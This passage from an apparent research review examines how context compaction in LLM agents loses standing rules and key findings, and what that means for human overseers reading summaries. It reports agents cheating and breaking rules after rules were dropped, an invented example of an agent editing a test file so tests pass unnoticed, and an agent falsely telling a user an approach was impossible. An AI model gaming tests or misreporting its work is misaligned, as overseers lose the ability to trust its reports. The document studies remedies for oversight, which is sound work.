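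Across a larger set of episodes, models broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it didn't. That set includes episodes in which Chen tried to get the rule removed. But when other models regraded 81 compaction episodes, the result was nearly the same, with no violations in the 18 cases where the rule survived and violations in 40 per cent of the other 63.

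The loss mattered mostly for rules that a model would not follow without being told. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models already tend to refuse, such as revealing someone's personal data. Standing rules are usually of the first sort, since there is no need to prohibit something the agent would never do.

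In ProgramBench the link between missing rules and cheating is much weaker. Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it. Their detailed results support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which had broken a rule before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it cheated. The two GPT models had done so in only one of their 21 runs with cheating. Most of their cheating came after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule, but these models dropped most of the rules at almost every compaction, so the timing is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the cheating.

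Salle and colleagues tested whether agents were more likely to break a rule after it was dropped from a summary. They took the runs with no violation before the first compaction and counted violations between each summary and the next. Agents broke 0.6 per cent of the dropped rules and 0.3 per cent of the kept ones, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 violations involved the ban on using the internet. In the sessions with real users, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones, which could also be due to chance.

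These results are consistent with the other two experiments. Wang and colleagues and Chen both made sure the agent would soon have a reason to do what the rule prohibited, whereas an agent in ProgramBench could go from one compaction to the next without having such a reason. A lost rule is dangerous when the remaining work calls for the prohibited action, and these studies don't show how often that happens in practice.

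### Long histories and short summaries

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing rules and inserted each into long histories of ordinary chats, work with tools, and research tasks. On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived summarisation.

That average covers eight ways of compacting a history, and their results vary widely. Two of them don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes words that seem uninformative, and both lost almost every rule. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, the four combinations of open-weight model and prompt kept an average of 9 per cent of the rules, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 50 per cent, even though it had longer histories to summarise.

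GPT-5.4-mini got both its best and worst results with a prompt that reserved a section of the summary for constraints. It scored 98 per cent on research tasks, where the user had written almost nothing except the original request, and 7 per cent on chats, where the rule was one sentence among hundreds of user messages. Reserving a section for constraints evidently does not guarantee that the model will find them.

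Rules that users had stated themselves did not survive much better. Wang and colleagues found 126 of these in requests to fix software, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. Survival rates were far higher in Salle and colleagues' real sessions, even for instructions about how to work. The difference in models may explain much of the gap, since those sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas Wang and colleagues used smaller open-weight models for this test.

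Rules were less likely to survive when the history was longer. In the tool-use histories, survival reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens even the best open-weight set-up kept only 36 per cent of the rules. The summaries stayed about the same length while covering roughly ten times as much material, which left less room for each rule.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found a similar pattern in four other set-ups. As they increased the input from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made little difference. When a model summarised the same history ten times, the summaries also varied more for long inputs than for short ones. They didn't check whether rules survived, but a rule kept in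 one such summary could well be missing from another.

Chen set a limit on the length of the summary. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the survival rate of the rule dropped from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. The 15-word limit is an extreme case, since it allows hardly more than a sentence. But lack of space can't explain most of the losses that Wang and colleagues measured. Their summaries of the longest histories ran to several hundred tokens, which left room for a typical rule of one sentence.

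### Whether purpose explains the losses

Standing rules may be lost because the model fills its summary with what it needs to continue the task. The sessions with real users fit this explanation well, since an agent needs information about what it is building but can build it without a record of what it mustn't touch. Task scores also fit. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, of the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, so the summaries evidently preserved enough to do the work. However, when the researchers counted any run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Compaction may not have caused that decline, because longer runs also give agents more chances to cheat.

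Training could reinforce the tendency. *RECAP* points out that a reward for completing the task gives only indirect feedback on the summaries. If a summary omits a rule and the agent still completes the task, the reward doesn't discourage the omission.

Some rules are lost simply because nobody told the model to include them in the summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Eighteen had an instruction to include the user's goals or constraints, two had a weaker version, and nine had none. Most had an instruction to include decisions or next steps.

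A rule's position also affects whether it survives. With the best open-weight set-up, Wang and colleagues found that 36 per cent of rules in the tool-use histories survived when they came at the start, 57 per cent when they came in the middle and 80 per cent when they came at the end. The summary's purpose was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. They suggest that a model attends more to text close to the request for a summary. Users typically state standing rules at the start of a job, where the fewest survived.

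Repetition could also explain the gap between features and rules. An agent building a feature mentions it repeatedly in its plans, code and test results, while an agent obeying "don't touch the payment module" may never mention the module. By compaction, the feature could appear in 50 places and the rule in one. Wang and colleagues found that rules survived more often when users repeated them, though most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions. Salle and colleagues' data can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of purpose.

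The best test would be to give a model the same history several times and change only the stated purpose of the summary. Wang and colleagues came close when they added a sentence to one prompt asking for every lasting constraint. In the chats, the share of constraints that survived rose from 1 to 25 per cent with one model and from 3 to 38 per cent with another. So the stated purpose affects what survives, but most constraints still disappeared even when the prompt asked for them.

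### From rules to findings

These survival rates don't measure how often an overseer's summary would lose a key claim. They are for standing rules, which tell the agent how to behave and which the overseer may well have written. The overseer needs a summary to report what the agent did and found. Findings may also survive better than rules, because the agent often needs its findings to continue.

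But compaction can change even the findings that an agent needs. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which a user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal came out with broken lines. The agent worked out how to fix this in the way the user had asked, but its history was compacted before it had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

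Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the program's standard summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Every one of those summaries recorded the agent's open question as a negative result, and agents then treated that result as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that appeared only in the summary. When they repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Terra, a much newer model than those in the other studies, none of 20 runs with the standard summary kept to the plan.

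The case involves one decision in one session, and the agent had stated that decision only in its private reasoning, which the program doesn't pass to the summariser. But an overseer's summariser could face the same limitation, because many companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary of it. The error is also more worrying for oversight than an omission, since an overseer who reads that something is impossible has no obvious reason to look further.

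Min and Chen found similar changes in summaries from AppWorld, a test in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. In one task, a user asked an agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original instruction was still in the agent's context, but the agent followed the summary's version. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent carried out a particular entry in the summary, and in 15 of these the entry had restated the task with a different meaning. The 35 runs came from only ten kinds of task, so the proportions might not hold elsewhere.

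Losses would probably be smaller in oversight than in compaction, because an overseer could ask for a different kind of summary, as Sumers and colleagues did for their reviewers, and the original log would usually still exist. The experiments still suggest testing the summariser separately from the overseer. In *Governance Decay*, Chen paired summaries by one model with agents running on another, and violations depended mainly on which model had written the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7 per cent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53 per cent of the time with DeepSeek's. A capable overseer who relied on a poor summariser would have the same problem.

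When a compaction drops a rule, an overseer who reads only the agent's compacted history may also miss that the agent broke it. Suppose the user in the invented example had begun by telling the agent not to change any tests. A compaction at entry 300 drops that rule, and at entry 412 the agent edits the test file. The next summary records that the agent "updated the program and its tests". An overseer with only this summary would see a routine repair, and would need the user's original message to see that the agent had broken a rule.

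## Ways to keep and check key claims

If someone identifies a key claim in advance, developers can usually preserve it by storing it outside the summary. Claims that nobody identified in advance are much harder to protect, because an omitted claim leaves nothing in the summary to check.

### Storing rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues propose an extractor that collects standing rules from the user's messages, so the summariser no longer has to decide whether a rule is worth keeping. In chats, the extractor kept 90.3 per cent of the rules, while a prompt asking the summariser for every lasting constraint kept at most 38 per cent. The extractor did slightly better on the other kinds of history. They then asked a model to choose between two answers to each question, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. With the extractor, the share of answers that followed the rule rose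 from about 54 per cent, close to guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. The extractor took at most about 13 seconds to process a history of 100,000 tokens.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen tested a similar remedy, a program that keeps the rules in a protected block, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still implies them. Violations fell from 30 per cent to zero across all seven models. The inserted rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-token history. Agents didn't become overcautious, and completed 99 per cent of similar actions that the rule allowed, such as emailing someone inside the company.

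Simpler measures also help. Chen tested a compaction method that always keeps the oldest message, and it led to no violations, compared with a violation rate of 26 per cent for ordinary summaries. But this works only if the user states every rule at the start. Users can also label a rule as an important constraint. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use histories, labelling raised the rules' survival rate from 9 to 22 per cent with one prompt and from 24 to 38 per cent with another, far below what the extractor achieved.

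These methods miss anything that doesn't look like a rule. Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy in a company document. Chen's method can protect only rules that the program can quote, not ones that the user merely implied. Keeping a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the inbox experiment showed.

An overseer could protect findings in a similar way by listing in advance which kinds of event to copy. For the invented work log, a program could copy every edit to a test file to the top page, including entry 412, without any model judging how important each edit is. But the program would miss an agent's change to the settings that control which tests run, unless someone had listed that too. And if the log contained 40 routine edits to test files, the copied entries would leave little room on the page for anything else.

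### Links to the source

*TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reading tool for academic papers that links each summary statement to its source. A model summarises each paragraph in two to five key points and copies out the text that supports each one. It then summarises each section from the key points below it. Readers can hover over a point to see its evidence or open a section for more detail.

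Because the evidence is copied from the source, a program could check that the quoted words appear there, although that wouldn't show that they support the point. Above the lowest level, the model's input contains only other key points, so a reader may have to follow several links to reach the paper.

There is little evidence on how much such links help. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, five computer science researchers each read one paper with TreeReader and another as a PDF. On average, they found information more easily with TreeReader, but some had trouble finding specific details. The study did not measure how many claims the summaries lost.

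Participants also had questions to answer as they read, so they knew what to look for. An overseer may not, and if a page omits the finding about the test file, its links would not lead to entry 412. The citations in Anthropic's monitoring reports have the same limitation.

### Removing unsupported statements

Another approach is to delete statements that have no source. Min and Chen do this with Source-Judged Compaction, which splits each new summary into entries and retrieves the most relevant tool outputs from the history. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The program deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Most of the deleted entries are the summariser's own plans and interpretations.

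In 667 ordinary summaries, the judge found no source for 18 per cent of all entries and 68 per cent of entries that listed remaining work. These figures are probably too high, because the judge tends to reject entries that do have a source. Few of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but the summariser kept writing new ones, so the program has to check every summary.

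Min and Chen had agents attempt each task three times and measured the share of tasks they solved every time. The method raised this share by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The largest gain was from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent for agents that kept their full history. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task, and because the summaries were shorter, the agents and summarisers used slightly fewer tokens in total.

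Deleting unsupported statements from a summary does not restore what the summary omitted. It would leave "The agent repaired the fault, and all tests pass" unchanged, because the log supports both claims. In Min and Chen's tasks, deleting a misleading entry helped partly because the agent could still consult the user's instruction in its context. An overseer who has only the top page has no earlier text to consult.

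Deletion can remove a key claim. The judge recognised only 64.2 per cent of the entries that had a source, and entries without a source were correct almost as often (90.6 per cent) as entries with one (92.2 per cent). In one task, the program deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message, and one of the two models then failed the task in two of its three runs. A suspicion is especially vulnerable to deletion because it is an interpretation. The finding about the test file mentions an edit that appears in the log, so it should pass, but the judge might reject a vaguer entry such as "the test results may be unreliable".

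### Finding omissions

To find an omission, a checker needs some idea of what the summary should contain. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gets this from the agent's next steps. Normally, an agent waits for the summary and then works from it, so its later behaviour fits the summary even if the summary is wrong. In Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the full history while a model writes the summary, and takes about two more steps in web research or four in programming before the summary is ready. A judge model then checks that the summary contains the facts and plans those steps relied on. If something is missing, the system repairs the summary from the full history before the agent starts using it.

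Unlike deletion, this can restore an omitted fact, which matters because omissions caused about 90 per cent of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found. Slipstream raised the share of tasks solved by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points and cut the average time per task by 11 to 40 per cent, since the agent no longer had to wait for the summariser. Without the judge, most of the time saving remained but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the check. The system needs spare computing capacity to run the summariser alongside the agent.

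Slipstream can catch only the omissions that affect the next few steps. In the programming tasks, 88 per cent of errors first showed up within three steps, and the system could not recover from those that appeared after it had adopted the summary. It could also miss the omission of a standing rule that doesn't come up during those steps. The problem is worse for an overseer, who may need information that never affects the agent's behaviour, such as entry 412 once the agent has accepted the test results.

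Asking a model what is missing works badly. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and Moore (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to identify the missing parts. The models struggled even though they had both versions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input, cannot easily attend to a gap because a gap contains no text.

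Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a task closer to checking a summary. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts, each pairing a clean note with a version containing one error. A judge model scored both notes, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed one the lower score, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Across eight judge setups, it did so for 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent when content had been omitted. Rewording the prompt or having the judge vote several times did not make its detection of omissions good enough to use. The weakness may be specific to models, because doctors in another study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

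Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A version that used a series of model calls flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the clean notes. A single-call version cost about a tenth as much per note. It flagged more of the notes with omissions, 36.9 per cent, but still missed almost two-thirds of them, and it also flagged 6.2 per cent of the clean notes.

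For a log of 600 entries, a list of every fact could be as long as the log, so someone has to decide which facts matter. Models can't yet do this reliably without guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of clinical details, the models' agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models given a written grading guide reached 0.66, although the two tests did not use the same models and details. An overseer would therefore benefit from writing down what counts as important before the summarising starts.

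Another option is to learn from past human summaries which details matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) trains a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. The model learns which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, then lists any such sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed the results for 25 hospital admissions. The system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one doctor confirmed as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model throughout. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13. These counts don't show how many omissions the system missed. Few organisations have a large collection of human summaries of agent logs, and past summaries may be a poor guide to new kinds of misconduct.

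If an overseer already has a particular fact in mind, there is a way to test whether the summary depends on it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and leave the summary alone. A model then calculates how probable the summary's words are given each version of the source:

change = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

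Altering a fact in the source should make the summary much less probable if the summary reports that fact, but should barely change its probability if the summary omits it.

When the method used several alterations of each fact, it gave a summary that omitted the fact a higher omission score than one that included it 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts did so 64 per cent of the time. With a single alteration, the first method's figure was 71 to 78 per cent, but it fell to 59 to 62 per cent when Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from wording. The test covered only 80 pairs of summaries, and someone still has to choose which fact to check.

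### Training the summariser

Training can change what a summariser keeps. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately, while Jeong and colleagues rewarded their summariser for correct answers to later questions and passed that reward back to earlier updates. They also rewarded each update for containing information that made the right answers easier to predict.

That extra reward has a loophole, because the model could earn it by writing plausible statements that fit the likely answers, whether or not it had read anything to support them. Jeong and colleagues close the loophole with a consistency condition, which rewards the model for writing words that depend on what it has just read:

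consistency = average log-probability of the summary's words given the previous summary and new passage − their average log-probability given neither

Statements taken from the passage raise the score because they are much more probable when the passage is in view, while invented statements don't raise it because the passage makes them no more probable.

The test used 338 scientific papers, with summaries of at most 500 tokens. A model answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone, losing points for wrong answers but not for saying that the information was insufficient. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100, summaries from a model that was only prompted scored 31.3. Training on the final answers alone raised this to 54.4, and the full method reached 66.4. Without the consistency condition, the method scored 51.5, so rewarding useful information alone did not improve on training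 on the final answers.

The prompted model needed summaries four times as long to do nearly as well as the full method (64.3). Training adds no extra work when the summariser is in use, but it requires many documents with questions and known answers, and the questions have to resemble the ones an overseer will ask. A summariser trained to keep the technical details of research papers could still omit an edit to a test file as routine.

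### Running several chains

An overseer can also have separate chains summarise the same log. Suppose each of two chains keeps a claim with probability 0.6. If their losses are independent, both lose it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one final summary contains it with probability 0.84. A third chain would raise this to 0.94.

Extra chains help less if they tend to lose the same claims. If r is the correlation between the two chains' results, the probability that at least one keeps the claim is 0.84 − 0.24r. At r = 0.5 it is 0.72, and at r = 1 it is 0.6, so the second chain adds nothing. Using a different model or prompt, or dividing the log at different points, may reduce the correlation. Wu and colleagues' book summaries changed considerably when the text was divided at different points. Models from different developers can still be similar, so the correlation has to be measured.

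The overlap between two summaries also gives a rough estimate of how many findings both have missed. Suppose each reports 30 findings and 18 appear in both. The second summary then contains 60 per cent of the findings in the first. If the chains are independent, it should contain about 60 per cent of all the findings, which suggests a total of 50. The two summaries report 42 between them, so about eight are missing from both. If the chains tend to lose the same findings, more than eight are missing.

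Using two chains doubles both the running cost and the amount the overseer has to read. If a model merges the two summaries to save reading time, a finding that appears in only one of them could be lost in the merge. Two chains also produce more false alarms. If each chain independently invents a warning 5 per cent of the time, the overseer will see at least one invented warning almost 10 per cent of the time.

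### Why similarity scores are too lenient

Developers need to measure what their own system's summaries lose to tell whether any of these remedies works there. The easiest measures compare the overall meaning of a summary with that of its source, but they are too lenient. *SciZoom* includes 21,295 machine-learning papers with one-line summaries written by their authors. These lines average 20 words, while the full papers in the collection average about 12,000. Even so, when *SciZoom* used each line to search for its paper's abstract by similarity of meaning, the right abstract came first 81.3 per cent of the time.

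This shows that a 20-word line keeps enough of the topic to distinguish one paper from thousands of others, which *SciZoom* presents as evidence that the meaning survives. But 20 words can't hold all of a paper's conditions, exceptions and failed experiments, so a high score on this test doesn't show that any of them survived. Similarly, "The agent repaired a fault in the payment program" could identify the right work log among thousands without giving any reason to reject the repair.

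Some similarity scores also hardly vary between models. When models listed the papers' contributions, the best model's wording overlapped with the reference lists about twice as much as the worst model's (29.8 against 15.4 per cent). The same two models scored 87.6 and 84.2 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. A summary that dropped one decisive sentence might lose only a fraction of a point on such a score.

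Checking for contradictions doesn't catch omissions. At least 89 per cent of the models' one-line summaries followed logically from the abstracts they had written, and at most 0.4 per cent contradicted them. This is good evidence that the summaries contained few inventions, but a summary can leave out a key claim and still follow from the abstract. The entailment scores of Acharjee and colleagues don't measure omissions either.

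### A test with planted claims

A better test is to plant key claims in realistic records, as in the proposed comparison of people and models, and see whether those claims reach the top summary. For work logs, developers could start with repairs that experts have checked and found sound. They would copy each log, add a finding that makes rejecting the repair the right decision, and adjust other entries to keep the log consistent. The system would then summarise both the altered copy and the original, for comparison, using the same models, prompts, length limits and number of levels as in normal use.

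Human-written summaries would be a poor standard for checking model-written ones. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Planting a claim in the log avoids this problem because the developers know what should appear in the top-level summary.

The planted findings should include different kinds of events, such as an edited test, a broken standing rule and a deleted backup. They should appear early, in the middle and late in the log, and their wording should vary in certainty from "certainly" to "may have". Some should be stated outright, while others should be clear only when two distant entries are combined, as when entry 412 records the test edit and entry 570 shows that the fault is still there. They should also match the style of the log. Fu and colleagues note that models are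 good at recalling surprising information in long texts, so an out-of-place sentence would probably survive more often than a real finding.

Some overseers would then judge each repair from the full log and others from the top page alone, and no one would judge both versions of the same log.

Graders who don't know which logs contain a planted finding would score the parts of each claim separately. The table shows how they might score five possible top pages.

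| Statement on the top page | Assertion | Hedge | Evidence (the edit) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests probably passed only because the agent edited the test file (entry 412). | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The tests passed only because the agent edited the test file (entry 412). | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The tests probably passed only because the agent edited the test file. | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
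| The agent updated the program and its tests (entry 412). | Lost | Lost | Vague | Kept |
| The agent repaired the fault, and all tests pass. | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Separate scores help developers choose a remedy. If the source is often missing, they can require links. If whole claims disappear, they can use the intermediate summaries to find the level where this happens, then change the prompt or length limit at that level.

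The logs with no planted findings show how often the system raises false alarms. A summariser that warned about the tests on every page would preserve every planted finding about tests, but its warnings wouldn't help readers tell real problems from false alarms.

The number of logs determines how strong a conclusion the developers can draw. If the true loss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of no losses in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Zero losses in 300 trials therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the loss rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, zero losses in n trials give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would require 3,000 trials without a loss. A single loss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. At three minutes a page, reading 300 top pages would take 15 hours.

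The trials must be independent, so 300 findings planted in ten logs would not be enough. The limit also applies only to the mixture of findings tested. With four kinds of finding, three positions and three levels of certainty, 300 trials leave only about eight for each combination, and zero losses in eight trials is consistent with a loss rate of up to 31 per cent. Developers would need about 300 trials with hedged findings in the middle of a log to show that the system loses less than 1 per cent of them.

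Developers would also need to repeat the test for each kind of record. In Wang and colleagues' study, rules survived far better in research tasks than in chats, so a good result on programming logs would be weak evidence of how well the system summarises conversations.
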